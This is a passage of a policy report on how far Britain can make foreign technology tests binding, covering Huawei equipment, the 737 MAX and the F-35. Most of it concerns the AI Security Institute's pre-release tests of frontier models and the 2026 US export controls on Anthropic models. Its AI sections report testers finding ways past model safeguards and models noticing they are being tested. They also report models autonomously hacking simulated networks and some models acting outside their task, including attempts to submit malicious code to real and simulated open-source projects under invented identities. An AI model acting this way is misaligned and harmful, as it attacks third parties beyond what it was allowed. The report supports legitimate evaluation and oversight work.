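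Enforcement has been less visible. The communications regulator, Ofcom, collects information on the operators' progress, but the minister decides whether they have complied. When someone asked for a list of breaches, Ofcom replied that it did not hold one (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Tarre (2026) reports in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that removing Huawei's equipment has taken longer than the industry expected. The government has also closed the oversight board and replaced it with what it called "stronger departmental governance arrangements" (quoted in TelcoTitans, *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*). The public has therefore lost the yearly reports that made the Banbury tests unusually open.

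### The 737 MAX: trusting another country's test

Aviation regulators can keep an aircraft out of service, but before 2019 most of them relied on the country that designed it to do the detailed testing. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if they meet international minimum standards. Agreements between individual authorities go further. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new Boeing, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focused on novel features and on differences between American and European rules, and accepted much of the FAA's other work. The FAA did the same for Airbus, which spared both agencies from repeating years of work.

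The weakness was that the FAA itself relied on Boeing, whose employees did many of the checks on its behalf. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. During development Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the tail, but some of the FAA staff who decided what pilots should know did not learn of the change.

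The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA accepted the design later that month. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the documents Boeing submitted contained no assessment of the MCAS flight-control software as a complete system. Foreign regulators had accepted the design without that assessment. They could legally have demanded more, but they had no obvious reason to examine a system that Boeing had presented as a minor addition to a familiar aircraft.

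On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused its MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The estimate did not oblige the FAA to ground the aircraft. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

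An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the major authorities responded in this order.

| March 2019 | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Tells Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX |
| 12, afternoon | Britain | Bans it from British airspace, including flights passing over |
| 12, evening | European Union | Suspends MAX flights across EASA's area |
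| 13, morning | Canada | Bans it from Canadian airspace |
| 13, afternoon | United States | Grounds it |

None of the first three regulators had tested the aircraft again or identified the fault. Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and the regulators did not want to wait for proof that the causes were the same. The British authority said it was acting as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. The FAA, by contrast, said on 12 March that it had found no basis for a grounding, and by the next day it was almost alone in that position.

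Canada and the United States both said they changed their minds because new satellite tracking data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA also cited evidence from the crash site. The order of events therefore does not prove that foreign pressure forced Washington to act, although flying an aircraft that most of the world had banned must have become harder to defend.

When Britain banned the MAX, only five of the aircraft on the British register were flying, but the ban covered any airline flying the MAX to, from or over Britain.

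### What Europe and Canada demanded

In April 2019 EASA set four conditions for the aircraft's return, instead of simply waiting for the FAA to approve Boeing's repairs. EASA would approve every design change itself, without delegating the work, and carry out its own wider review of the design. Investigators would have to understand the two accidents well enough, and pilots would need adequate training. The review went beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight controls. EASA's pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020, a few weeks after a team from Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, had done so.

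All the authorities agreed on the main repairs. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot overpower the pilots. Boeing also had to separate some wiring, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Europe and Canada then added their own requirements. Both wanted pilots to be able to silence false alarms from the "stick shaker", a loud vibrating stall warning that had distracted the crews in both accidents. Canada also set its own training requirements. EASA temporarily banned autopilot use on one type of high-precision approach, and Boeing committed to EASA that it would develop another source of data on the wing's angle.

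The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. Canada followed on 20 January 2021, and the EU and Britain a week later. China approved the repairs in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, by which time trade and politics may have mattered as much as safety.

Boeing had strong reasons to meet the foreign demands. The grounding had cost it more than $20 billion, and refusing EASA would have kept the aircraft out of a huge market, while a procedure for silencing an alarm cost very little. In the earlier test for leverage, *L* was far greater than *C*. The extra source of data was more expensive, and Boeing won a delay of several years in adding it. In 2022 Congress wrote both improvements into law, requiring airlines to fit them to existing aircraft after the FAA approved the largest version of the MAX. European and Canadian regulators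 had thus helped to change the rules in the country that built the aircraft.

### The F-35: a threat not to buy

Britain helped develop the F-35 but never had the kind of access to the aircraft's software that it had to Huawei's. It joined the programme as the most senior foreign partner and contributed $2 billion. British pilots and engineers worked on the aircraft, and British companies make about 15% of each one by value. The United States kept the source code, which contains the F-35's most sensitive secrets.

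By 2006 British ministers feared that they would be unable to repair the F-35, fit British weapons to it or adapt it to a new enemy without American approval. In March that year Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not be able to buy the aircraft without the necessary technology. The British government was also annoyed that the Pentagon planned to cancel a second F-35 engine that Rolls-Royce was helping to develop.

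The threat was reasonably credible. Britain planned to buy up to 150 aircraft, about 5% of the expected total, and losing those sales would have raised the price for everyone else. It had not yet ordered the two aircraft carriers the jets would fly from, so it could still have redesigned the ships for another aircraft, though at considerable expense. That December the Commons Defence Committee urged ministers to turn to a "Plan B" if they did not get the assurances they wanted.

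In May 2006 President Bush and Tony Blair had announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the F-35 with "operational sovereignty". On 12 December Drayson signed Britain up to the next stage of the programme, saying that he now had the assurances he needed. Ministers gave few details of these assurances in public, but they evidently did not include the full source code, because in November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international side, told Reuters that no partner country would receive it.

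Britain did get control over its own mission data. The aircraft uses these files to recognise the radars, missiles and other aircraft around it, so that it can warn the pilot and suggest a safe route. Crews need new files when they deploy to a different region or an enemy changes its equipment. British and Australian specialists write and test the files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, in a laboratory that the two countries share with Canada. The laboratory's tools come from the American programme. A British squadron also tests the whole aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

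These testers can check whether a British F-35 identifies a threat correctly. If it does not, they cannot rewrite the central software themselves and have to ask the programme for a change. Such requests can achieve little, as the slow arrival of British weapons shows. In July 2025 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported that the F-35 would not carry Britain's Meteor and Spear 3 missiles until the early 2030s. It blamed Lockheed Martin's performance, the low priority that the wider programme gave to Meteor, and the Ministry of Defence's own contracts.

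Israel negotiated more freedom with its F-35s. It fits them with its own electronic warfare equipment and weapons, and has a specially equipped aircraft for testing these. This suggests that the United States can relax its limits for a partner when it wants to. The best time for Britain to ask for similar freedom was before it ordered its aircraft carriers. By 2012 it had found that fitting them with catapults for a different version of the F-35 would cost about £2 billion, which made it harder to threaten to drop the jump-jet version.

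### What makes a test binding?

A test's quality is separate from its force. Banbury's informative tests found hundreds of real faults, while the FAA's binding test approved an aircraft with a fatal fault. The table compares what gave each test its force.

| | Huawei before October 2022 | Huawei since then | 737 MAX | F-35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester could examine | Source code and equipment | Source code and equipment | Boeing's design data, and the modified aircraft in flight | The aircraft and Britain's mission data |
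| Could a bad result keep the product out? | Only if operators or ministers chose to act | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Only if Britain refused to buy |
| Cost to Britain of refusing | Up to £2 billion and a delay to 5G | Higher for fibre than for 5G | Disruption for a few airlines | New aircraft and redesigned carriers |
| Who could cut off the tester's access | Huawei or Washington | Huawei or Washington | Boeing, at the price of losing approval | Washington |

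Legal control of market entry matters most, because it decides what happens when nobody acts. The MAX would have stayed grounded in Europe if EASA had done nothing after March 2019, whereas the untested system in the messaging case stayed in use when its operator did nothing. A legal requirement also gives the supplier a reason to cooperate. Boeing handed over data and aircraft because the MAX could not carry passengers in Europe until EASA was satisfied. AISI sees unreleased AI models only because their developers agree to show them, and no British law makes AISI's approval a condition of sale.

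A regulator with that power still has to be willing to use it, which depends largely on whether the country can manage without the product. Airlines could lease other aircraft or cancel flights, so grounding the MAX was expensive but bearable. Britain could replace Huawei in 5G because Ericsson and Nokia sold similar equipment, and even then it allowed more than seven years for the change. In fibre, where Nokia would have been the only supplier left, the NCSC accepted a risk it would normally have rejected. A law requiring tests would have little effect if everyone knew that ministers would waive it rather than lose the product.

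The supplier must also be unable to withdraw access. Banbury was vulnerable because Huawei owned it. In December 2020 the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money, staff and purchasing expired, and Huawei was late in renewing it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products to test that year, and the HCSEC Oversight Board complained about it. Both problems were small and neither seems to have been deliberate, but they show how an owner could have obstructed the tests.

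British law could have required Huawei to keep sending equipment for testing as a condition of staying in the market, but it could not have overridden the American rule that stopped the shipments. Huawei had strong reasons to comply with the British tests but could not do so lawfully. The US government has even more direct authority over an American supplier, which would have to obey its orders regardless of what it had promised a British tester.

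## How do Britain's pre-release tests of AI models work, and what do they change?

AISI's tests of unreleased American models have led developers to repair weak safeguards and have given the British government advance warning of what new models can do. Cases in which the tests changed a company's decision to release a model are harder to find.

### From a taskforce to an institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023 with £100 million. That November, Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should help test their models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the developers had yet to give the institute early access.

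The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks to security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than bias or freedom of speech.

In 2025 AISI's website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In December the government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world. AISI pays less than the private sector but has hired researchers from Google DeepMind and other leading developers. In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's directors by then were Henry de Zoete, a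 former adviser to Sunak, and Nate Burnikell.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have agreed to share frontier models with AISI before release, as Marta Granados Hernández wrote in 2026 for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that these agreements depend on goodwill.

### From an offer of access to a published result

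The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its testing procedure in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The details have probably changed since, but the main steps are still recognisable in its November 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI does much of the work before a company offers a model. It designs the tests, decides how to score them and outlines its report, a practice called preregistration. This saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder for anyone to choose a convenient way to present the results afterwards. AISI gives each company and each test a code name, and only people on a named list can see the details.

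The company then gives AISI access to the model. AISI asks for the version that the public will use and for a "helpful-only" version, which will follow dangerous instructions that the public version would refuse. It also asks to switch safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). Tests with the safeguards off show how dangerous the model would be if a criminal got past them, and tests with them on show how hard they are to get past. The company's engineers also discuss the model with AISI and share results from their own tests.

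*Early lessons* describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checks and a report. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to draw out the model's full abilities by hand. The deepest tests take several weeks and may include experiments on whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than with an internet search.

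AISI does not always have that long. It ran its main hacking test on GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Half of the twelve runs took more than 15 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days.

AISI aims to report its findings to the company before launch, so the company can act on them. The public often waits longer. AISI published the GPT-6.2 Astra results on 1 December, about two weeks after customers gained access to the model.

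*Early lessons* does not specify who may remove material from a published result. AISI has good reason to leave out some things, such as a company's trade secrets or a working method for bypassing its safeguards. AISI is also part of a government department, so ministers presumably make the final decision within government. A developer may be able to get cuts without a formal right to them, because AISI will want access to its next model. AISI's first published results, in May 2024, identified models only by colours such as Red and Purple. It now names the models and publishes unflattering figures about them, despite wanting to keep its access.

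### What the testers cannot see

AISI's requests suggest that the models usually stay on the developers' computers. It asks to fine-tune them through an online connection and wants companies to promise not to log its tests. Without that promise, a company could read the questions and train its next model to do well on them. Its list of requests did not include the weights or the training data, so AISI has no copy of the model to keep studying if the company closes the connection.

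A developer may keep changing a model after AISI has tested it, so AISI cannot be sure that it tested the version the public gets. The engineers at Banbury had a similar problem, because they could not be sure that the code they read was the code in Huawei's products. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, which would give it more time, but it acknowledged that nobody had worked out how similar a proxy must be to the final model. AISI can repeat its tests once the model is public. Matching results would be reassuring but would not prove that the two versions were the same.

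Models also often infer that they are probably being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

Money also limits the tests. A model can often get further on a hard task with more computing time. AISI therefore warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests might make a model look safer than it is, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

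The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs nobody's permission to test models whose weights are public. It reports on its website that two leading Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as private models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American companies withdrew their models, AISI could still study abilities close to the frontier, but it would lose several months of warning.

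### Testing Claude Mythos in April 2026

AISI's first joint tests with its American counterpart, in late 2024, covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Sonnet completed 36% of the hacking tasks that AISI rated as apprentice level, and within eighteen months AISI needed much harder tests.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. According to CEPA, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess the model's safety. AISI published its findings within a week.

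The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two sorts of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos completed them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests only a few skills, whereas a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

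Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems it had to cross first, so the result is weak evidence about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

AISI concluded that Mythos, once given access to a network, could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. The simulated company had no security staff to respond to the attack, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. CEPA's article therefore overstates this finding when it reports that AISI had warned of a model able to break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

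In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

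### When a test reached the real internet

That summer, AISI's own testing went wrong. It had given models internet access during hacking tests, to match what a real attacker would have, and had turned off the filters that block misuse. In a small number of runs, the models acted against real people and systems outside their task. AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 such actions (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

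The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) credits the NCSC with supporting this work. The pause shows that testing dangerous models is itself risky, and that a government needs secure facilities as well as access to the models.

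The incident also prompted AISI to run a new test before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, checking whether the model would attack targets that nobody had told it to attack. This time another AI model simulated the entire scenario, including the internet, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system. In 29.2% of the simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target relies on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It invented false identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

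The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, made unsanctioned attacks less often than Astra did. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so the results show what the filters have to stop rather than how often the public version would carry out an attack.

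### The hardest range falls in November

After Mythos completed The Last Ones, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for a model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their safeguards against hacking turned off. The figures in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

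| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 out of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 out of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known tricks, the two Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

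Twelve successes out of twelve are hard to attribute to luck, since a model that usually succeeded three times in four would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 3% of the time. The test itself raises larger doubts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. In April AISI had said that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. Zero Energy had stronger protections than The Last Ones but still had no active defenders.

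### Flaws that companies fixed

AISI's clearest effect has been on safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the model's protections against biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before release, according to CEPA. The vulnerabilities might have let a user obtain dangerous advice, but making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and skill, so CEPA exaggerates in claiming that they would have let users develop biological weapons.

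In its own account that September, OpenAI said it had let AISI examine unreleased safeguards and follow the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. It said AISI's reports had led it to change its software, adjust how it enforced its rules and retrain some filters. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after AISI found a way to hide harmful requests from its filters.

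In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens. Outsiders can't easily judge these counts, because AISI and the companies have good reason to keep the details secret. A dozen minor gaps might matter less than one that anybody could exploit. The companies might also have found some of the flaws themselves, though their own testers had either missed them or not yet looked when AISI found them.

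### Warnings to the British government

AISI's findings reach ministers and the NCSC without passing through a company's press office. In April 2026, after its Mythos results, AISI advised organisations to install security updates promptly, restrict access to their systems and keep good logs. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

The tests may have affected spending too. The chancellor's October package included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". AISI's results that year would have helped justify the spending, though ministers could also point to a rise in real attacks.

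AISI can give warnings like this without any power over the developer. Even if OpenAI had ignored AISI completely, the NCSC would still have known to prepare for attackers with much better tools. But these warnings are most useful when they come early, and AISI depends on developers' cooperation to give them early.

### Influence on other countries' tests

AISI was the first state-backed body of its kind, and many governments have followed. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia joined Britain in founding an international network of such institutes in 2024. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say Britain often helped. Some of these countries would surely have started testing models anyway, so AISI's influence is easier to see in how they test.

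Its most widely used contribution is Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models. A tester uses it to write tasks, give a model tools such as a web browser, and score the answers. Because the code is public, another institute can repeat a test to see whether it gets the same result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the industry's standard tool.

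AISI's engineers decide how the main version of Inspect develops, which gives Britain some influence over testing methods. But Britain gains little leverage from this because Inspect is open source. Anyone can copy it and keep using it, so Britain could not withdraw Inspect from a government that displeased it.

### Did a test ever change a release?

Anthropic announced its restriction of Mythos before AISI published its evaluation. AISI's results supported the decision and may have made it easier to defend, but they do not show that AISI's testing caused Anthropic to keep the model off the market.

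With GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI alone decided whether the model's safeguards were good enough. The company rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical" on its own scale of dangerous abilities, and AISI said its results supported that rating. OpenAI released the model with safeguards. Public customers did not get the version that AISI tested, so the release was not necessarily reckless.

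Companies are more willing to repair a safeguard than to postpone a release, largely because a repair is less of a burden. Retraining a filter takes a few days or weeks, and a company would rather hear about a weakness from AISI than from a newspaper. A month's delay could lose it customers and its lead over a rival. In the terms of the earlier test for leverage, *C* is small for a repair and large for a delay, and AISI can't threaten a penalty that would raise *L* enough to match the larger *C*.

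### What the companies gain

Developers open their models to AISI partly because they get expert help at public expense. AISI has staff who have worked at leading developers. It has also tested more than 30 frontier models, by CEPA's count, so it can compare one company's safeguards with those of its rivals, which a developer's own testers cannot easily do.

A government institute can also draw on secret intelligence. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and what real groups have tried. Much of that information is classified, and a private company could not lawfully collect it all. AISI can use it to design tests without showing it to the developer.

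The companies also gain credibility. A developer has an interest in calling its own model safe, so an outside assessment carries more weight with customers and politicians. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

None of these benefits is unique to Britain. The American government has run its own classified tests of AI models since June 2026, and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in particular dangers. A threat by AISI to stop testing a company's models would therefore have little force, because the company could partly replace a good reviewer while Britain would lose its early access to frontier models. AISI's best protection is to remain better than the alternatives.

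### Approval without power?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, argued in 2024 that voluntary testing left companies in control of what AISI could examine, and that nothing obliged them to act on its findings. The institute did not object to the quality of AISI's work, which it has since described as "world-leading", according to CEPA. A weak arrangement could do harm if it reassured people too much, because a company can truthfully announce that the British government has tested its model, and few customers will ask how long the tests lasted.

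AISI has never claimed to certify models. *Early lessons* explains that the science was too young to assure anyone confidently that a system was safe. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) repeats that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI wants to develop good practices with the companies first, and some of these might later become formal standards. The practical case for this order is that a law fixing today's tests in place would soon be out of date, as Zero Energy already was when AISI first used it.

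Developers have mostly objected to duplication. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained in 2024 that companies could not meet different requirements in every country. More recently, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an American-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed an American standards body. Both proposals allow for outside scrutiny but would move its centre to Washington.

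AISI's publications are a fair answer to the charge that it merely approves what companies do. It reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets in more than a quarter of its simulations, and it also reported the failure of its own controls in August. A body that existed to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish either finding. The charge that AISI lacks power is harder to answer, because publishing its findings still leaves the decision with the developer.

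Britain may also become reluctant to offend the companies whose models AISI tests, because it needs their help. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British laboratory for biological security, which the chancellor announced alongside AISI's extra money. There is no evidence that the gift has affected any test, but it gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

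Even a company willing to share its models with AISI may not be free to do so. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI went 17 days without access to new models from the two companies.

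## What happened when Washington restricted Britain's access in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government cut Britain off from Anthropic's two newest models by legal order. In September it asked American companies to keep new models from AISI until its own agencies had tested them. Both restrictions ended within weeks. The September request probably did more damage to AISI's work, because AISI had finished its pre-release tests of the June models before the order arrived.

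### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most hacking requests. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to stop every foreign national from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

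The letter relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation, aimed at foreign military intelligence, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it can take effect the day it arrives because it requires no published rule or consultation.

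Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The legal theory was also new. The weights never left Anthropic's computers, and foreign users only sent questions and received answers. The Harvard Law Review treats as unsettled whether a company "exports" anything by replying to a foreigner's prompt. In 2009 the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not an export. Anthropic complied with the order, and the controls ended before any court could decide the question.

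Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no quick way to separate its users by nationality. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom used it through other companies' software, where Anthropic could not see who they were. A single German engineer using it at a firm in Ohio could have put Anthropic in breach of the restriction.

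Washington may have wanted a total shutdown. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that officials meant to force Anthropic to withdraw the models while they assessed the danger, and were not targeting Britain or Europe. The United States had no law allowing it to recall an AI model domestically, but a ban on foreign users had the same effect. The McMahon Act of 1946 had likewise imposed a general ban that affected Britain.

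### Why did Washington act?

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This brief reason matched the regulation he was using but did not explain why he acted that day.

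The immediate cause seems to have been a warning from Amazon, whose researchers thought they had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Duncan (2026) adds in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that officials had considered export controls some weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos. They held off when Anthropic withdrew that access.

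Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

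Washington was already in a political quarrel with Anthropic when it restricted access. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the access restriction was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Washington could therefore cut off an ally's access on one department's authority, without hearing from the diplomats or defence officials who might have spoken up for that ally.

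AISI had also looked for weaknesses in Fable 5. On 16 June a member of the House of Lords said AISI had found ways round the safeguards on both models, some of which might have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that AISI had tested both models before launch, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Anthropic said no tester had found a universal way round the safeguards. If the peer was right, AISI's findings did not delay the launch, while a finding by Amazon led Washington to take the models off the market within days.

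### Restoration in two steps

Downing Street spent the following days asking Washington to exempt Britain. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to every country, as City AM reported. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was expected to raise the issue with Trump at that week's G7 summit in France. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the shutdown a reason to build more British AI.

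The first easing of the restrictions, on 26 June, helped only American organisations. Lutnick let "trusted partners", a list of major American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) explains that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A British engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use the model, but engineers in London generally could not. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

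On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the change to security commitments Anthropic had made. The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing safeguards.

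The final letter, quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, allows the department to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Britain regained access on the same day as everyone else, and there is no public sign that its lobbying restored access any sooner.

### Did AISI lose access too?

AISI almost certainly lost access to both models on 12 June, but neither AISI nor the British government appears to have said so publicly. The order covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic announced it was removing access for all users, with no exception for government testers. Four days later the minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, but did not mention AISI's access.

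Coleman and Lawrence make the clearest statement in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, where they write that the controls "cut AISI off". Lawrence is a former Treasury adviser, but they cite no document and do not say when AISI's access returned.

There is better evidence that AISI had the model back by the end of July. AISI (2026) says that in July it identified an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests. If AISI regained access when the controls ended, it had been without the model for about 18 days. The gap could have been longer, since Anthropic had to restore restricted users separately, or shorter, if the department quietly gave AISI a licence.

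AISI therefore probably lost a few weeks of follow-up work because of the interruption. British companies and public bodies that had started using Fable 5 lost more, as did defenders who wanted to use Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their own systems. Around the end of July Narayan told Paul Sandle of Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model. He was open to regulation if it would help, but did not propose any.

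### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

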